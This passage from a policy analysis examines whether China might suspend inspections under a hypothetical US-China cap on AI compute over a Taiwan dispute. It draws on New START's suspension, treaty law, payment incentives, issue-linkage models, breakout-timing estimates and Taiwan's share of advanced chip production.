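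Exceeding the quota takes chips, buildings, electricity and months of work, and is hard to reverse. Washington could interpret a cancelled inspection as a protest about Taiwan, but 100,000 extra chips would look like a bid for the lead in AI. The United States would then have a strong reason to drop its own limit, and it would start with at least three times as much compute as China. China would lose American restraint, the main thing it gained by signing. A government that wanted to punish Washington over Taiwan without giving up the deal would stop the inspections and keep to the quota.

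That distinction is reassuring only if Washington can tell that China is still within its quota. Once the inspectors have left, a suspension in which China keeps to the quota may look the same from outside as the first month of a secret breakout.

### Russia's suspension of New START

Russia made almost this choice in February 2023, over Ukraine. The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. Each country had to accept 18 inspections a year, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. says Russia’s suspension of new START treaty “invalid”*. They also exchanged full data every six months, notified each other when they moved or scrapped a weapon, and met at least twice a year in a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The commission in the example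 bargain could be modelled on that one.

Russia withdrew from these arrangements in stages. Both countries had paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, the same month as China's eight suspensions, Russia barred American inspectors and complained that its own lacked equal access. In November it called off a commission meeting in Egypt. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia first said the meeting was only postponed, then refused to set a new date because of American statements and actions over Ukraine. On 21 February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and a week later it stopped sending data and notifications. American officials noticed immediately that inspections were not happening, but took months to learn that a dispute over access had become a political suspension.

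Moscow's reasoning was close to Wang Yi's argument about the oasis and the desert. Two weeks before Russia announced that it was suspending New START, its Foreign Ministry said that concessions on the treaty would be inappropriate until Washington reviewed its "hostile policy", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. The Biden administration replied that the war did not excuse Russia from its obligations. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, said that Moscow's decision only showed how important it was to stand behind Ukraine, according to the association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. If Russia hoped the suspension would weaken American support for Ukraine, it had no visible effect.

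Russia nevertheless said that it would keep to the numerical limits, and it repeated this as late as December 2024.

#### The American response

Washington copied Russia's steps and went no further. In March 2023 it began withholding its own data, and in June it stopped reporting the status and location of its missiles and launchers. According to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia’s violation of New START* (2023), it also revoked visas, which in practice kept Russian inspectors out. It stopped sharing data from its missile tests as well. The news agency APA (2023) reports that Washington had told Moscow about the measures in advance, called them reversible and kept to New START's central limits.

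In a compute deal, the same response would hurt China more than it hurt Russia. New START set equal limits for the United States and Russia, while China would lose its ability to monitor a country with three times its quota. China would also lose payments, which Russia did not receive under New START. Both differences should make Beijing more reluctant to start a suspension.

#### What the United States could still verify

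Satellites can count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. In *New START's Uncertain Future*, the Deep Cuts Commission (2023), a group of American, Russian and German experts, expected the United States and Russia to remain fairly confident about each other's missiles, launchers and bombers, but to become less confident about warheads over time.

The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) reached much the same conclusion, expressing high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits in 2024. But Russia was close to the warhead limit when it last sent data, and may have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of the year. Inspectors used to choose one missile at a base and count its warheads by eye, up to ten times a year, and the State Department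 thought the risk of such a check also deterred false declarations. The department could no longer certify that Russia was complying and called this a serious concern, but it did not find that Russia's conduct threatened American security.

The commission was no help, because Russia had stopped that too. When Washington proposed an emergency session in March 2023, Moscow promptly refused.

Large data centres, like missile silos, are visible, but it is much harder to establish how many chips they contain and what those chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten report a lower limit of 10 megawatts for satellite detection, but this comes from a single automated search, which missed every smaller data centre in its sample. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same type of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a deliberately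 hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If the cap were 20.2 million chips and all chips were alike, China's quarter would be about 5 million. A hidden site of 100,000 chips would then put it 2% over its quota, and a million hidden chips would put it 20% over. Without inspectors, Washington could probably rule out a doubling of China's compute in large data centres but not an excess of a few per cent.

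The comparison with New START understates the risk to a compute deal in one respect. Washington had about nine years of New START inspections to draw on when they stopped, and Russia could not change its nuclear forces quickly. A compute deal might be only a year old when a crisis came, and either country could start a forbidden training run on chips already in a data centre. This would require no new construction, so satellites would show nothing unusual.

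#### What followed the treaty's expiry

New START was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and its text did not allow another extension. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the central limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump initially seemed interested, but in January he said, "If it expires, it expires" (Congressional Research Service, *Extension of New START Central Limits*, 2026). The United States never responded to the offer, and the treaty lapsed after 15 years (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*).

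Putin made the offer after more than five years without inspections, which made it harder to accept. Critics doubted his good faith because he had proposed limits without verification. Some supporters wanted inspections to restart before the treaty expired, so that both countries would have a reliable starting point. But many opponents cared more about China and wanted the United States to be free to put more warheads on its existing missiles, so Washington might have let the treaty lapse even if Russia had never suspended it.

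The lapse also ended the ban on interfering with the other country's satellites and similar means of monitoring, so the last source of information on compliance lost its legal protection. Trump, Xi and Putin called for fewer nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but their call does not restore inspections.

New START therefore offers some support for both sides of the argument about a compute cap. Russia seems to have kept close to its limits for years after suspending verification, which suggests that a government can observe limits while refusing to have them verified. But no easing of tensions brought verification back before the treaty expired.

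### China's record with binding treaties

China is not known to have suspended a binding arms control or environmental treaty over Taiwan. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992 and stayed in it after the US sale of F-16s to Taiwan that September. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for regular international inspections, in April 1997, the same month that Newt Gingrich visited Taipei. In August 2022 China stopped its climate talks with Washington but remained in the Paris Agreement.

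China's conduct outside treaties is less reassuring. Some American analysts suspected that reported Chinese missile transfers to Pakistan in late 1992 were retaliation for the US sale of F-16s to Taiwan. If they were right, China quietly broke a political pledge about missile exports but left its treaties in place.

Two Chinese vetoes at the United Nations are closer precedents for the risk to inspectors. In January 1997 China vetoed a mission of 155 military observers to verify a ceasefire in Guatemala, which had diplomatic relations with Taiwan. It let the mission go ahead ten days later. In February 1999 it vetoed the renewal of a UN peacekeeping force in Macedonia, weeks after that country recognised Taiwan. Beijing said the force was no longer necessary, but most other governments saw a connection. China was entitled to use its veto, so it broke no obligation in either case, but it was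 willing to block neutral monitors over Taiwan in places where it had little else at stake.

China suspended no such treaty in any of the twelve disputes over Taiwan since 1992 counted in the previous section, but twelve cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk. The record is statistically consistent with a true suspension rate of up to about 22% per dispute. With three or four prominent disputes a decade, a rate that high would make at least one suspension in ten years more likely than not.

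The treaties are also poor comparisons. The chemical weapons treaty has more than 190 members and employs international inspectors, so if China shut them out over an American arms sale, it would offend many governments that had no part in the sale. A compute deal between two countries would lack that protection, because the inspectors would be American and shutting them out would wrong only the United States. None of these treaties gave the United States a larger allowance than China, either. China's record suggests that it is unlikely to break a binding limit casually, but not whether it would keep admitting American inspectors during a crisis.

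### What treaty law allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for suspending a treaty, and three of its articles bear on whether China could legally suspend a compute treaty over Taiwan. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

- **Article 57** lets a state suspend a treaty if the text provides for it or if all the other parties agree.
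- **Article 60** lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it, wholly or in part, after a "material breach" by the other. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without a valid reason or violates a provision that is essential to its purpose.
- **Article 62** covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do under the treaty.

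A visit to Taipei would meet none of these conditions. The example bargain has no suspension clause, and Washington would hardly agree to a suspension aimed at itself. An arms sale might break an American commitment about Taiwan, but it would not violate a treaty about chips. China could argue under Article 62 that American respect for the three communiqués was the basis of all its agreements with Washington. But the sale would not radically change the task of counting processors, and courts almost never accept this ground. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube.

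Beijing has a better argument outside the convention, under the law of state responsibility. A state that has been wronged may temporarily withhold something it owes the wrongdoer, even if the two obligations concern different subjects. China could therefore present an arms sale as a breach of the 1982 communiqué and the suspension of inspections as its countermeasure. Washington would answer that the communiqués are political statements that create no legal duties, and that the response was disproportionate. A court would be unlikely to settle the dispute, because neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

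Treaty law would help China much more if the United States stopped the payments. The payments compensate China for its smaller quota, so they are arguably essential to the treaty's purpose. A lasting failure to make them could well be a material breach, which would entitle China to suspend its side of the deal under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

Washington told Moscow in March 2023 that its suspension of New START was legally invalid, but Moscow ignored this for three years, and the legal argument did not bring inspectors back to Russia. The law would still affect how other governments viewed the suspension of a compute deal and how easily the two sides could resume it, since a state that claims only to have suspended a treaty admits that the treaty still exists.

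### The payments could stop first

The record on chips suggests that Washington might interrupt the deal sooner than Beijing would, although most discussion of the hostage argument assumes that Beijing would be the one to do it. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States made at least four major changes to the terms on which Chinese companies could obtain or use Nvidia's AI chips. Two were restrictions and two were relaxations.

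Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, for China to comply with earlier American export controls. In April 2025, during a tariff war, the Trump administration required a licence for the chip, which halted sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The H200, a much more powerful chip, followed a similar course. Trump said after meeting Xi in 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 his administration began reviewing applications case by case. It also charged a 25% tariff on the chips when they entered the United States on their way from the factory in Taiwan to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that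 ended on 25 October 2026, but three weeks later its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them.

Kress did not explain the decision, and Washington may not have caused it. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. China was refusing much of what the United States was willing to sell. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

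This matters for the example bargain because licensed chips are one of its three incentives. If Beijing would rather build its own chip industry, the chips are worth less to China than American negotiators might suppose, and Washington would gain less leverage by withdrawing the offer. But Chinese companies clearly want the chips, and Beijing can lift an import ban more easily than it can fix a shortage of good domestic chips. Tariff relief might be a more dependable incentive, although Washington can reverse that too.

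#### The controls of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, as Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need American licences to import them, because Washington sees a high risk that the chips will go on to China. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence before renting large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

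The US moved to curb China's access to AI chips for reasons unrelated to Taiwan. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes a department under pressure at home after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. It adds that Trump often makes threats or takes action on technology before he meets Xi. Either domestic pressure or an upcoming meeting with Xi could therefore interrupt a payment to China, even in a year when relations over Taiwan were calm.

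The rule also shows how the two governments could disagree about whether one side had stopped providing a promised benefit. The example bargain counts chips located in the two countries, so a Chinese company that rented computing in Malaysia would be using chips outside China's quota. Washington could fairly say that restricting such rentals protects the cap. Beijing could fairly reply that it had accepted a smaller quota in return for better access to American technology, and that the restriction reduced that access.

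China's reaction was angry but restrained. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion that went against what the two governments had agreed. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but did not name any, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

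#### The threat over minerals

Critical mineral exports were an obvious candidate for interruption. In December 2024, a day after an earlier round of American chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and weapons. In November 2025 it suspended most of the ban for a year, and that suspension was about to expire. China Money Network, writing just after the Shenzhen summit, cited the deadline and the Commerce Ministry's threat together as a test of China's restraint.

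On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027 but kept a separate ban on exports to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) linked the new date to the trade truce, which runs until 10 January. The first suspension lasted a year and this one lasts two months, so Beijing kept the threat of reviving the ban without carrying it out.

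China also responded to a technology dispute by threatening trade measures and left the AI dialogue alone. Three days after Washington issued the chip rule, Xi and Trump promised more cooperation on AI. This is mildly encouraging for a compute deal because it suggests that China may respond to a missed payment without disrupting inspections. But China could also have been protecting the summit it was hosting, and the two presidents expected to meet again in December.

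#### When the paid side stops complying

Iran's case shows what can happen when the benefits promised in a deal stop for good. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in steps it announced in advance. It did not sharply reduce inspectors' access until February 2021.

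Russia did the reverse. Iran wanted its benefits back, so it had a reason to let inspectors see the pressure increasing, whereas Russia was protesting about a war and had no payments to recover. In a dispute over Taiwan, China would probably act more like Russia and suspend inspections first. If China had lost its payments because of an American default, it might start by openly exceeding its quota, which is the graver act.

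The two kinds of crisis could also coincide. If China held large military exercises around Taiwan, members of Congress would probably demand an end to chip sales and tariff relief, whether or not Beijing had interfered with the inspections. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told China Money Network that Democrats were already signalling they would press for stricter chip controls when they took over Congress in January 2027. If the administration gave in to such demands, the United States would suspend its side of the deal first, giving China a better legal excuse to suspend its own than any visit to Taipei could.

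## What a suspension would cost each side, in value and in time

Both governments would lose something for as long as a suspension lasted, whichever stopped complying first. The size of China's loss would affect whether Beijing suspended the deal at all, and the speed of AI development would affect how long either government could wait for it to resume. No such deal exists, so nobody has measured these effects, and the calculations have to start from assumed numbers.

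### What China would give up

Suppose the chips, tariff relief and model access are worth a combined S to China each year, and the smaller quota costs it C each year, net of what it gains from American restraint. If China suspends the deal for D years, and during that time Washington withholds these benefits and China stops observing the quota, the suspension costs China (S − C) × D, plus any damage to its reputation.

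Assume that C is 7 and D is 1.25 years (15 months), about how long the planned climate work took to restart after August 2022. Assume also that a suspension is worth 5 to Beijing as a signal, because it makes American politicians more cautious over Taiwan or satisfies opinion in China. The three payments in the table are also assumptions, and the units are arbitrary.

| Yearly payment (S) | Yearly surplus (S − C) | Cost to China of a 15-month suspension | Net result for China with a signal worth 5 |
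|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | Gains 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.75 | Gains 1.25 |
| 15 | 8 | 10 | Loses 5 |

American negotiators would look for the smallest payment that China would accept, which is just above 7. That might get China to sign, but it would not deter it from suspending the deal, because China would lose almost nothing by doing so. To outweigh the value to China of the signal a suspension sends, the payment would have to exceed 11, more than one and a half times the minimum.

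Even a payment of 15 might not prevent a short suspension. China chooses how long a suspension lasts, and much of its value as a signal may come on the day it is announced. If the announcement alone were worth 5, China would lose about 0.67 for each month of suspension and would still be better off after any suspension shorter than seven and a half months. Generous payments may therefore do more to shorten suspensions than to prevent them.

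The formula also assumes that both governments drop their obligations completely. China might instead turn away the inspectors but keep to its quota, as Russia did with its missile limits. If Washington then stopped paying, China would be keeping to the quota without compensation and would lose S × D, which is 8.75 even at the lowest payment. If Washington kept paying in the hope of saving the deal, China would lose nothing and still gain 5. So the payments deter this kind of suspension only if Beijing expects Washington to stop them. American chip companies would lobby against stopping them, much as importers and exporters opposed ending China's trade status in 1994.

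Reputational damage could add to China's loss. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) treats reputation as the main reason for great powers to comply with a limit on training compute, assuming that they cannot shut down each other's AI development. To deter China, the reputational damage would have to exceed 1.25 at a payment of 10, and 5 at a payment of 7. The 2022 suspensions do not seem to have damaged Beijing's reputation that much. Washington itself signed the audit accord with China three weeks later. Beijing also has a reputation for firmness on Taiwan to protect, which may be part of the signal's value.

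### Whether a better deal is a better hostage

One objection to raising the payment is that the signal's value may not stay fixed at 5. Washington would pay 15 only for a cap it valued highly, and the more it values the cap, the more Beijing can hurt it by suspending the deal. If Beijing chooses which cooperation to suspend based on its value to Washington, as the record suggests, the signal's value should rise with the American loss.

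We can illustrate how much difference this makes by assuming that the signal is worth two-fifths of what the United States loses, and that the payments cost the United States as much as they are worth to China. The second assumption probably overstates their cost, since American companies profit from selling chips.

| Yearly value of the cap to Washington | Yearly payment | American loss over 15 months | Value of the signal to China | Cost to China | Does China gain? |
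|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 12.5 | 5 | 3.75 | Yes |
| 20 | 15 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 10 | No |
| 40 | 15 | 31.25 | 12.5 | 10 | Yes |

If Washington pays more for the same cap, China gains less leverage by suspending the deal, because Washington saves more money when the payments stop. The risk of suspension comes from a rise in the cap's value to Washington. If that value doubles from 20 to 40 while the payment stays at 15, Washington has more to lose and China again has a reason to suspend the deal.

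This result is awkward for people who think uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, since they should value the cap most. But such a catastrophe would reach China too. If Beijing shared the fear, it would value American restraint more, so C would fall, perhaps below zero, and China would have a large surplus before it received any payment. The objection is therefore most serious when Washington fears AI much more than Beijing does. Fentanyl cooperation was similarly lopsided, because most of the deaths were American and most of the policing was Chinese.

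### How linked issues can support each other

Besides compensating China, the payments might make the compute cap easier to enforce. By the reasoning in *Linkage Politics*, a strong trade agreement could help to enforce a weak one on compute. Bernheim and Whinston (1990) had already worked out this logic for companies in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, which identified conditions in which competing with each other in several markets helps companies to keep prices high.

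*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives a numerical example. Two firms share a market and both charge the monopoly price. Either could take the whole profit once by undercutting the other, but cooperation would then end and both would only cover their costs. Sharing is the better choice only if each firm gives the next period's profit at least half as much weight as this period's. In a second market, that weight is squared, as if rounds came half as often. Cooperation there requires a weight of at least 0.707 in the first market, because the square of 0.707 is one half.

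Two firms that give the next period a weight of 0.65 could cooperate in the first market but not in the second. However, if cheating in either market ends cooperation in both, a weight of 0.618 is enough to sustain it. Deterrence in the first market is stronger than necessary, and linking the markets lets the excess deter cheating in the second.

*Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* (Spagnolo 1999) applied this reasoning to governments. When two issues are separable, meaning that the value of one does not depend on what happens with the other, linking them only moves spare enforcement power from one to the other. When they are substitutes, linkage adds enforcement power, because a government that has already lost one source of growth, for example, would feel the loss of another more. Tariff relief and chip sales might be substitutes for China. When issues are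 complements, linkage reduces enforcement power, because losing one already removes much of the other's value. The right to hold a quota of chips and the right to buy good chips to fill it may be complements.

Linkage can also make no difference. Spagnolo (1999), in *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, notes that Bernheim and Whinston began with such a case. Identical firms in identical markets, with constant returns to scale, gain nothing from linking the markets, because both have the same surplus or shortage of deterrence. Trade could therefore support a compute cap only if the trade arrangements were stronger than they needed to be. Trade talks between China and the United States have survived every Taiwan dispute since 1992, which is promising, but the tariff wars suggest their strength is limited.

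### The risk that linkage brings in

The same threat can also spread a breakdown from one market to another. In another example, Thomas supposes that each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of a slump that a firm cannot tell apart from cheating by its rival, and that the firms respond to any slump by ending cooperation for good. If they treat the markets separately, the chance that cooperation ends in both is 1 in 16, and the chance that it ends in only one is 6 in 16. If they link the markets, a slump in either ends cooperation in both, and the chance of that is 7 in 16. Thomas admits that the firms' strategies are too simple, but in a more careful model, linking a market where firms can observe each other well to one with very frequent slumps can also destabilise the better market.

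Disputes over Taiwan resemble the market with frequent slumps. Beijing punished the Biden administration for a visit to Taiwan that the president had no power to forbid, just as a firm in the model punishes a rival for a fall in demand that the rival didn't cause. A compute cap with working inspections would be closer to the market where cheating is visible, so linking it to Taiwan might do more harm than good.

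If a compute deal has a 5% chance each year of breaking down for reasons of its own, such as a quarrel over hidden chips, its chance of lasting ten years is about 60% (0.95^10). An independent 5% yearly chance that a Taiwan crisis ends it would lower that to about 36% (0.95^20).

| Assumed yearly risk from the deal itself | Assumed yearly risk from Taiwan | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
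| 5% | None | 60% |
| 5% | 5% | 36% |
| 2% | 5% | 49% |

In the last row, linkage has strengthened the deal and reduced its own risk from 5% to 2%, which recovers about half of the loss. Even if linkage eliminated the deal's own risk, the chance of survival would only return to 60%. A linked deal with a 2% risk of its own would do as well as the unlinked one only if the risk from Taiwan were about 3% or less.

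The 5% for Taiwan is an assumption, but it is close to the historical rate. Two of the six significant suspensions in about 34 years are not known to have ended, a rate of about 6% a year. Treating the two risks as independent is slightly too pessimistic. If both tended to happen in the same years, they would overlap, and the deal would have a better chance than 36%.

A more basic problem with comparing 49% and 60% is that the United States cannot keep Taiwan out of the deal by itself. Beijing can impose punitive linkage on an agreement that contains no payments and never mentions Taiwan, as it did with climate talks. If the Taiwan risk exists either way, the realistic alternative to the linked deal is the one with a 36% chance, so the payments improve the odds. They make things worse only if they give Beijing a new reason to connect the deal to Taiwan, or if a dispute over chip sales is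 more likely to spread to the inspections than a dispute over Taiwan would have been.

The comparison changes again if China would refuse an unequal cap without payments, because the 60% then applies to a deal that China would not sign. A linked deal with a 49% chance of lasting the decade would on average complete almost seven of the ten years, compared with none without linkage. Part of that gain would be offset, because China would keep the chips it had bought, and a collapse might leave the two governments more suspicious of each other than if they had never tried.

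### How long a pause leaves to respond

A deal can survive a suspension only if both governments are willing to wait for it to end. Gan's November 2026 model provides a way to estimate how long they might be willing to wait. It covers a pause in which two countries stop research on more capable AI but continue safety research, while their compute stocks keep doubling every six months.

1. **The lead.** One country is six months ahead. If it stands still and the other secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's work. There is less to absorb as the gap closes, so the follower slows down.

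2. **The shrinking window.** Compute accumulates during the pause even though nobody uses it to build stronger models. A breakout that starts later therefore has more chips behind it. Catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two, although the visible lead has not changed.

3. **The temptation.** Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for an open race. A country that gets caught in time ends up in the race. With these values, a breakout stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%.

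4. **The cost of monitoring.** The shorter the window, the more intensively the two countries must monitor each other to reach 32%. Neither will spend more than 1.5, the difference between restraint and a race. At Gan's assumed price, that buys enough monitoring for a window of 6.89 months or longer.

5. **The date.** Catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost each country more than it gained from cooperating.

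In the channels that China closed in 2022, serious work took between 15 months (climate) and 25 months (theatre commanders) to begin or resume, roughly two to four times Gan's critical window. The table combines Gan's catch-up times with a 15-month suspension. It assumes that China begins a breakout on the day the inspectors leave and that the United States does nothing.

| Months since the pause began | Months China needs to catch up | Months between catching up and the inspectors' return |
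|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 9.3 |

The United States would notice the inspectors' departure the same day and could resume its own research before China caught up. In Gan's model, it would keep its lead if it moved fast enough. But resuming would end the pause, so an American president would have to choose, probably within a few months, between trusting that China was only protesting and giving up on the agreement. Preparing to restart would use up some of that time. In the model, a one-month delay in responding brings the last workable date forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. If Beijing again gave no end date, Washington could not know whether waiting was safe.

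China would run a similar risk if Washington shut out Chinese inspectors in return. Gan's main example assumes that China would have 12 months to answer an American breakout. In a variant where an American breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, growing compute shortens China's window too, to 7.0 months after a year, compared with 8.6 for the United States. A Chinese government that believed these figures would have a strong reason not to suspend inspections for long.

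A 32% chance of detection is also fairly low, and satellites, intelligence agencies and defectors might provide it without any inspectors. In that case, a suspension would do less damage than the table implies, but a breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time. A government that wanted to hold its rival's chance of success to 10% would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than either country in the model would pay for.

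### Assumptions behind the dates

The month 18.9 date depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, and the paper says no evidence guides its values for survival and strategic control. Halving the price of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. The pause covers a single round of decisions, with no false alarms or renegotiation. Repeated dealings might make cooperation easier, while false alarms would make it harder. The model also does not include a political suspension, since monitoring continues at the agreed level until somebody cheats.

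Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, but in the main example the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpassed human scientists in every field, even if the follower cheated throughout a 36-month pause. The leader would restart on schedule and reach that point in month 39.6. The follower would lose only because it is so weak, with its own research equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute.

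The example bargain would make China much stronger than that. Gan models several followers that rely less on the leader's work and more on their own. An agreement is possible until month 2.5 if the follower has the equivalent of about 18% of the leader's compute, but not at all if it has half. China's quota of one third falls between the two. This larger share would make the deal more attractive to Beijing but give Washington less time to respond. If monitoring cost half as much as assumed, an agreement could at least begin even with a follower that had as much compute as the leader, provided it was still six months behind.

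The threat to resume research may also not be credible. Gan takes some inputs from a scenario that is far more dangerous than the payoffs suggest, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat would not be believed and monitoring could not deter anyone. Safety research during the pause eventually makes a race less deadly and the threat more credible, but cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Strong fear of a race may therefore make it harder to threaten one, and Beijing could exploit that in a crisis.

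### How fast compute is growing

Gan assumes a doubling every six months, or fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is also slower than Gan assumes.

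Nine months seems the better estimate of the doubling time for chips accumulating across a country during a pause, although other measures are closer to the assumption. The compute used in frontier training runs has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, and Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year. Those figures describe how quickly leading companies have concentrated resources on their own work.

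Putting a nine-month doubling time into Gan's catch-up equation, while keeping catch-up at 12 months on the first day, moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to roughly month 27, still less than halfway through the five-year pause in Plan A. The critical window stays at 6.89 months because it depends on the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, so a suspension as long as those of 2022 would still be too long.

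#### If chip production stopped growing

A limit on chips could change the result more than slower growth would. In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the two countries froze their stocks, catch-up time would stay at its starting value. That value is 12 months in the main example, which is above 6.89, so the agreement would have no expiry date. The window would still be three months shorter than the shortest delay in the comparison with 2022.

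Better algorithms would probably prevent a complete freeze. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations in the initial training of the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A fixed stock of chips would therefore become more useful over time, and the window would continue to shrink, though probably more slowly than if the stock were also growing.

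The effect of a suspension also depends on whether the deal limits the chips that countries hold or the chips that factories make. The example bargain covers only holdings in the United States and China. Factories could go on supplying the rest of the world, and a government planning a breakout could try to divert some of those chips during a suspension. A worldwide limit on production would leave far fewer to divert. Its weak point would be China's own factories, which American inspectors could not watch once Beijing had shut the inspectors out. Those factories already matter, since a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's own Ascend chips has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is roughly 105,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten thought nobody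 could rule out.

### Four months' notice

Treaties often require a party to give notice before it leaves. Finke proposes four months' notice for an agreement on training compute between China and the members of NATO. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned gigawatt sites would take 12 months to build, but one developer completed a frontier data centre in about four, so the parties to the agreement might have only that long to react.

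Four months' notice is relatively short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years and the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) six months, although New START required only three. Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if every country capable of building frontier AI had joined, because such clauses in other treaties have led to disputes.

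In Gan's terms, four months' notice would easily cover a one- or two-month delay in restarting American research, if inspections continued until the notice ran out. The warning would be much less useful if the inspectors left on the first day, because a breakout could then begin at once. A notice requirement for withdrawal also wouldn't help if a government suspended the deal without leaving it, as Russia did with New START.

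## Whether Taiwan and AI compute are separate issues

Most of the chips that a compute cap would count come from Taiwan, although the hostage argument treats a crisis over the island as unrelated to chips. A smaller quota might also conflict with another interest that Xi Jinping names alongside Taiwan, and Donald Trump has spoken of American arms for the island as something to bargain with. If the two issues overlap this much, Beijing might have reasons beyond punishment for linking them.

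### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies, such as Nvidia, design. It produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a research group in Washington. That figure includes chips from TSMC's factories abroad. The industry analyst Handel Jones puts TSMC's Arizona site at 10% to 12% of the company's supply, according to SETN's *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. If TSMC's share is 90%, factories in Taiwan make roughly 80% of the most advanced chips.

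Packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, raises Taiwan's share further. A processor is useless without this step. In July 2026, every processor that TSMC made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips still went to Taiwan for packaging (James 2026, *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*). Chips from Arizona were still being sent there in December. So up to about 90% of the most advanced chips are either made or packaged in Taiwan. These figures include phone processors, so Taiwan's share of AI chips alone could be somewhat higher or lower.

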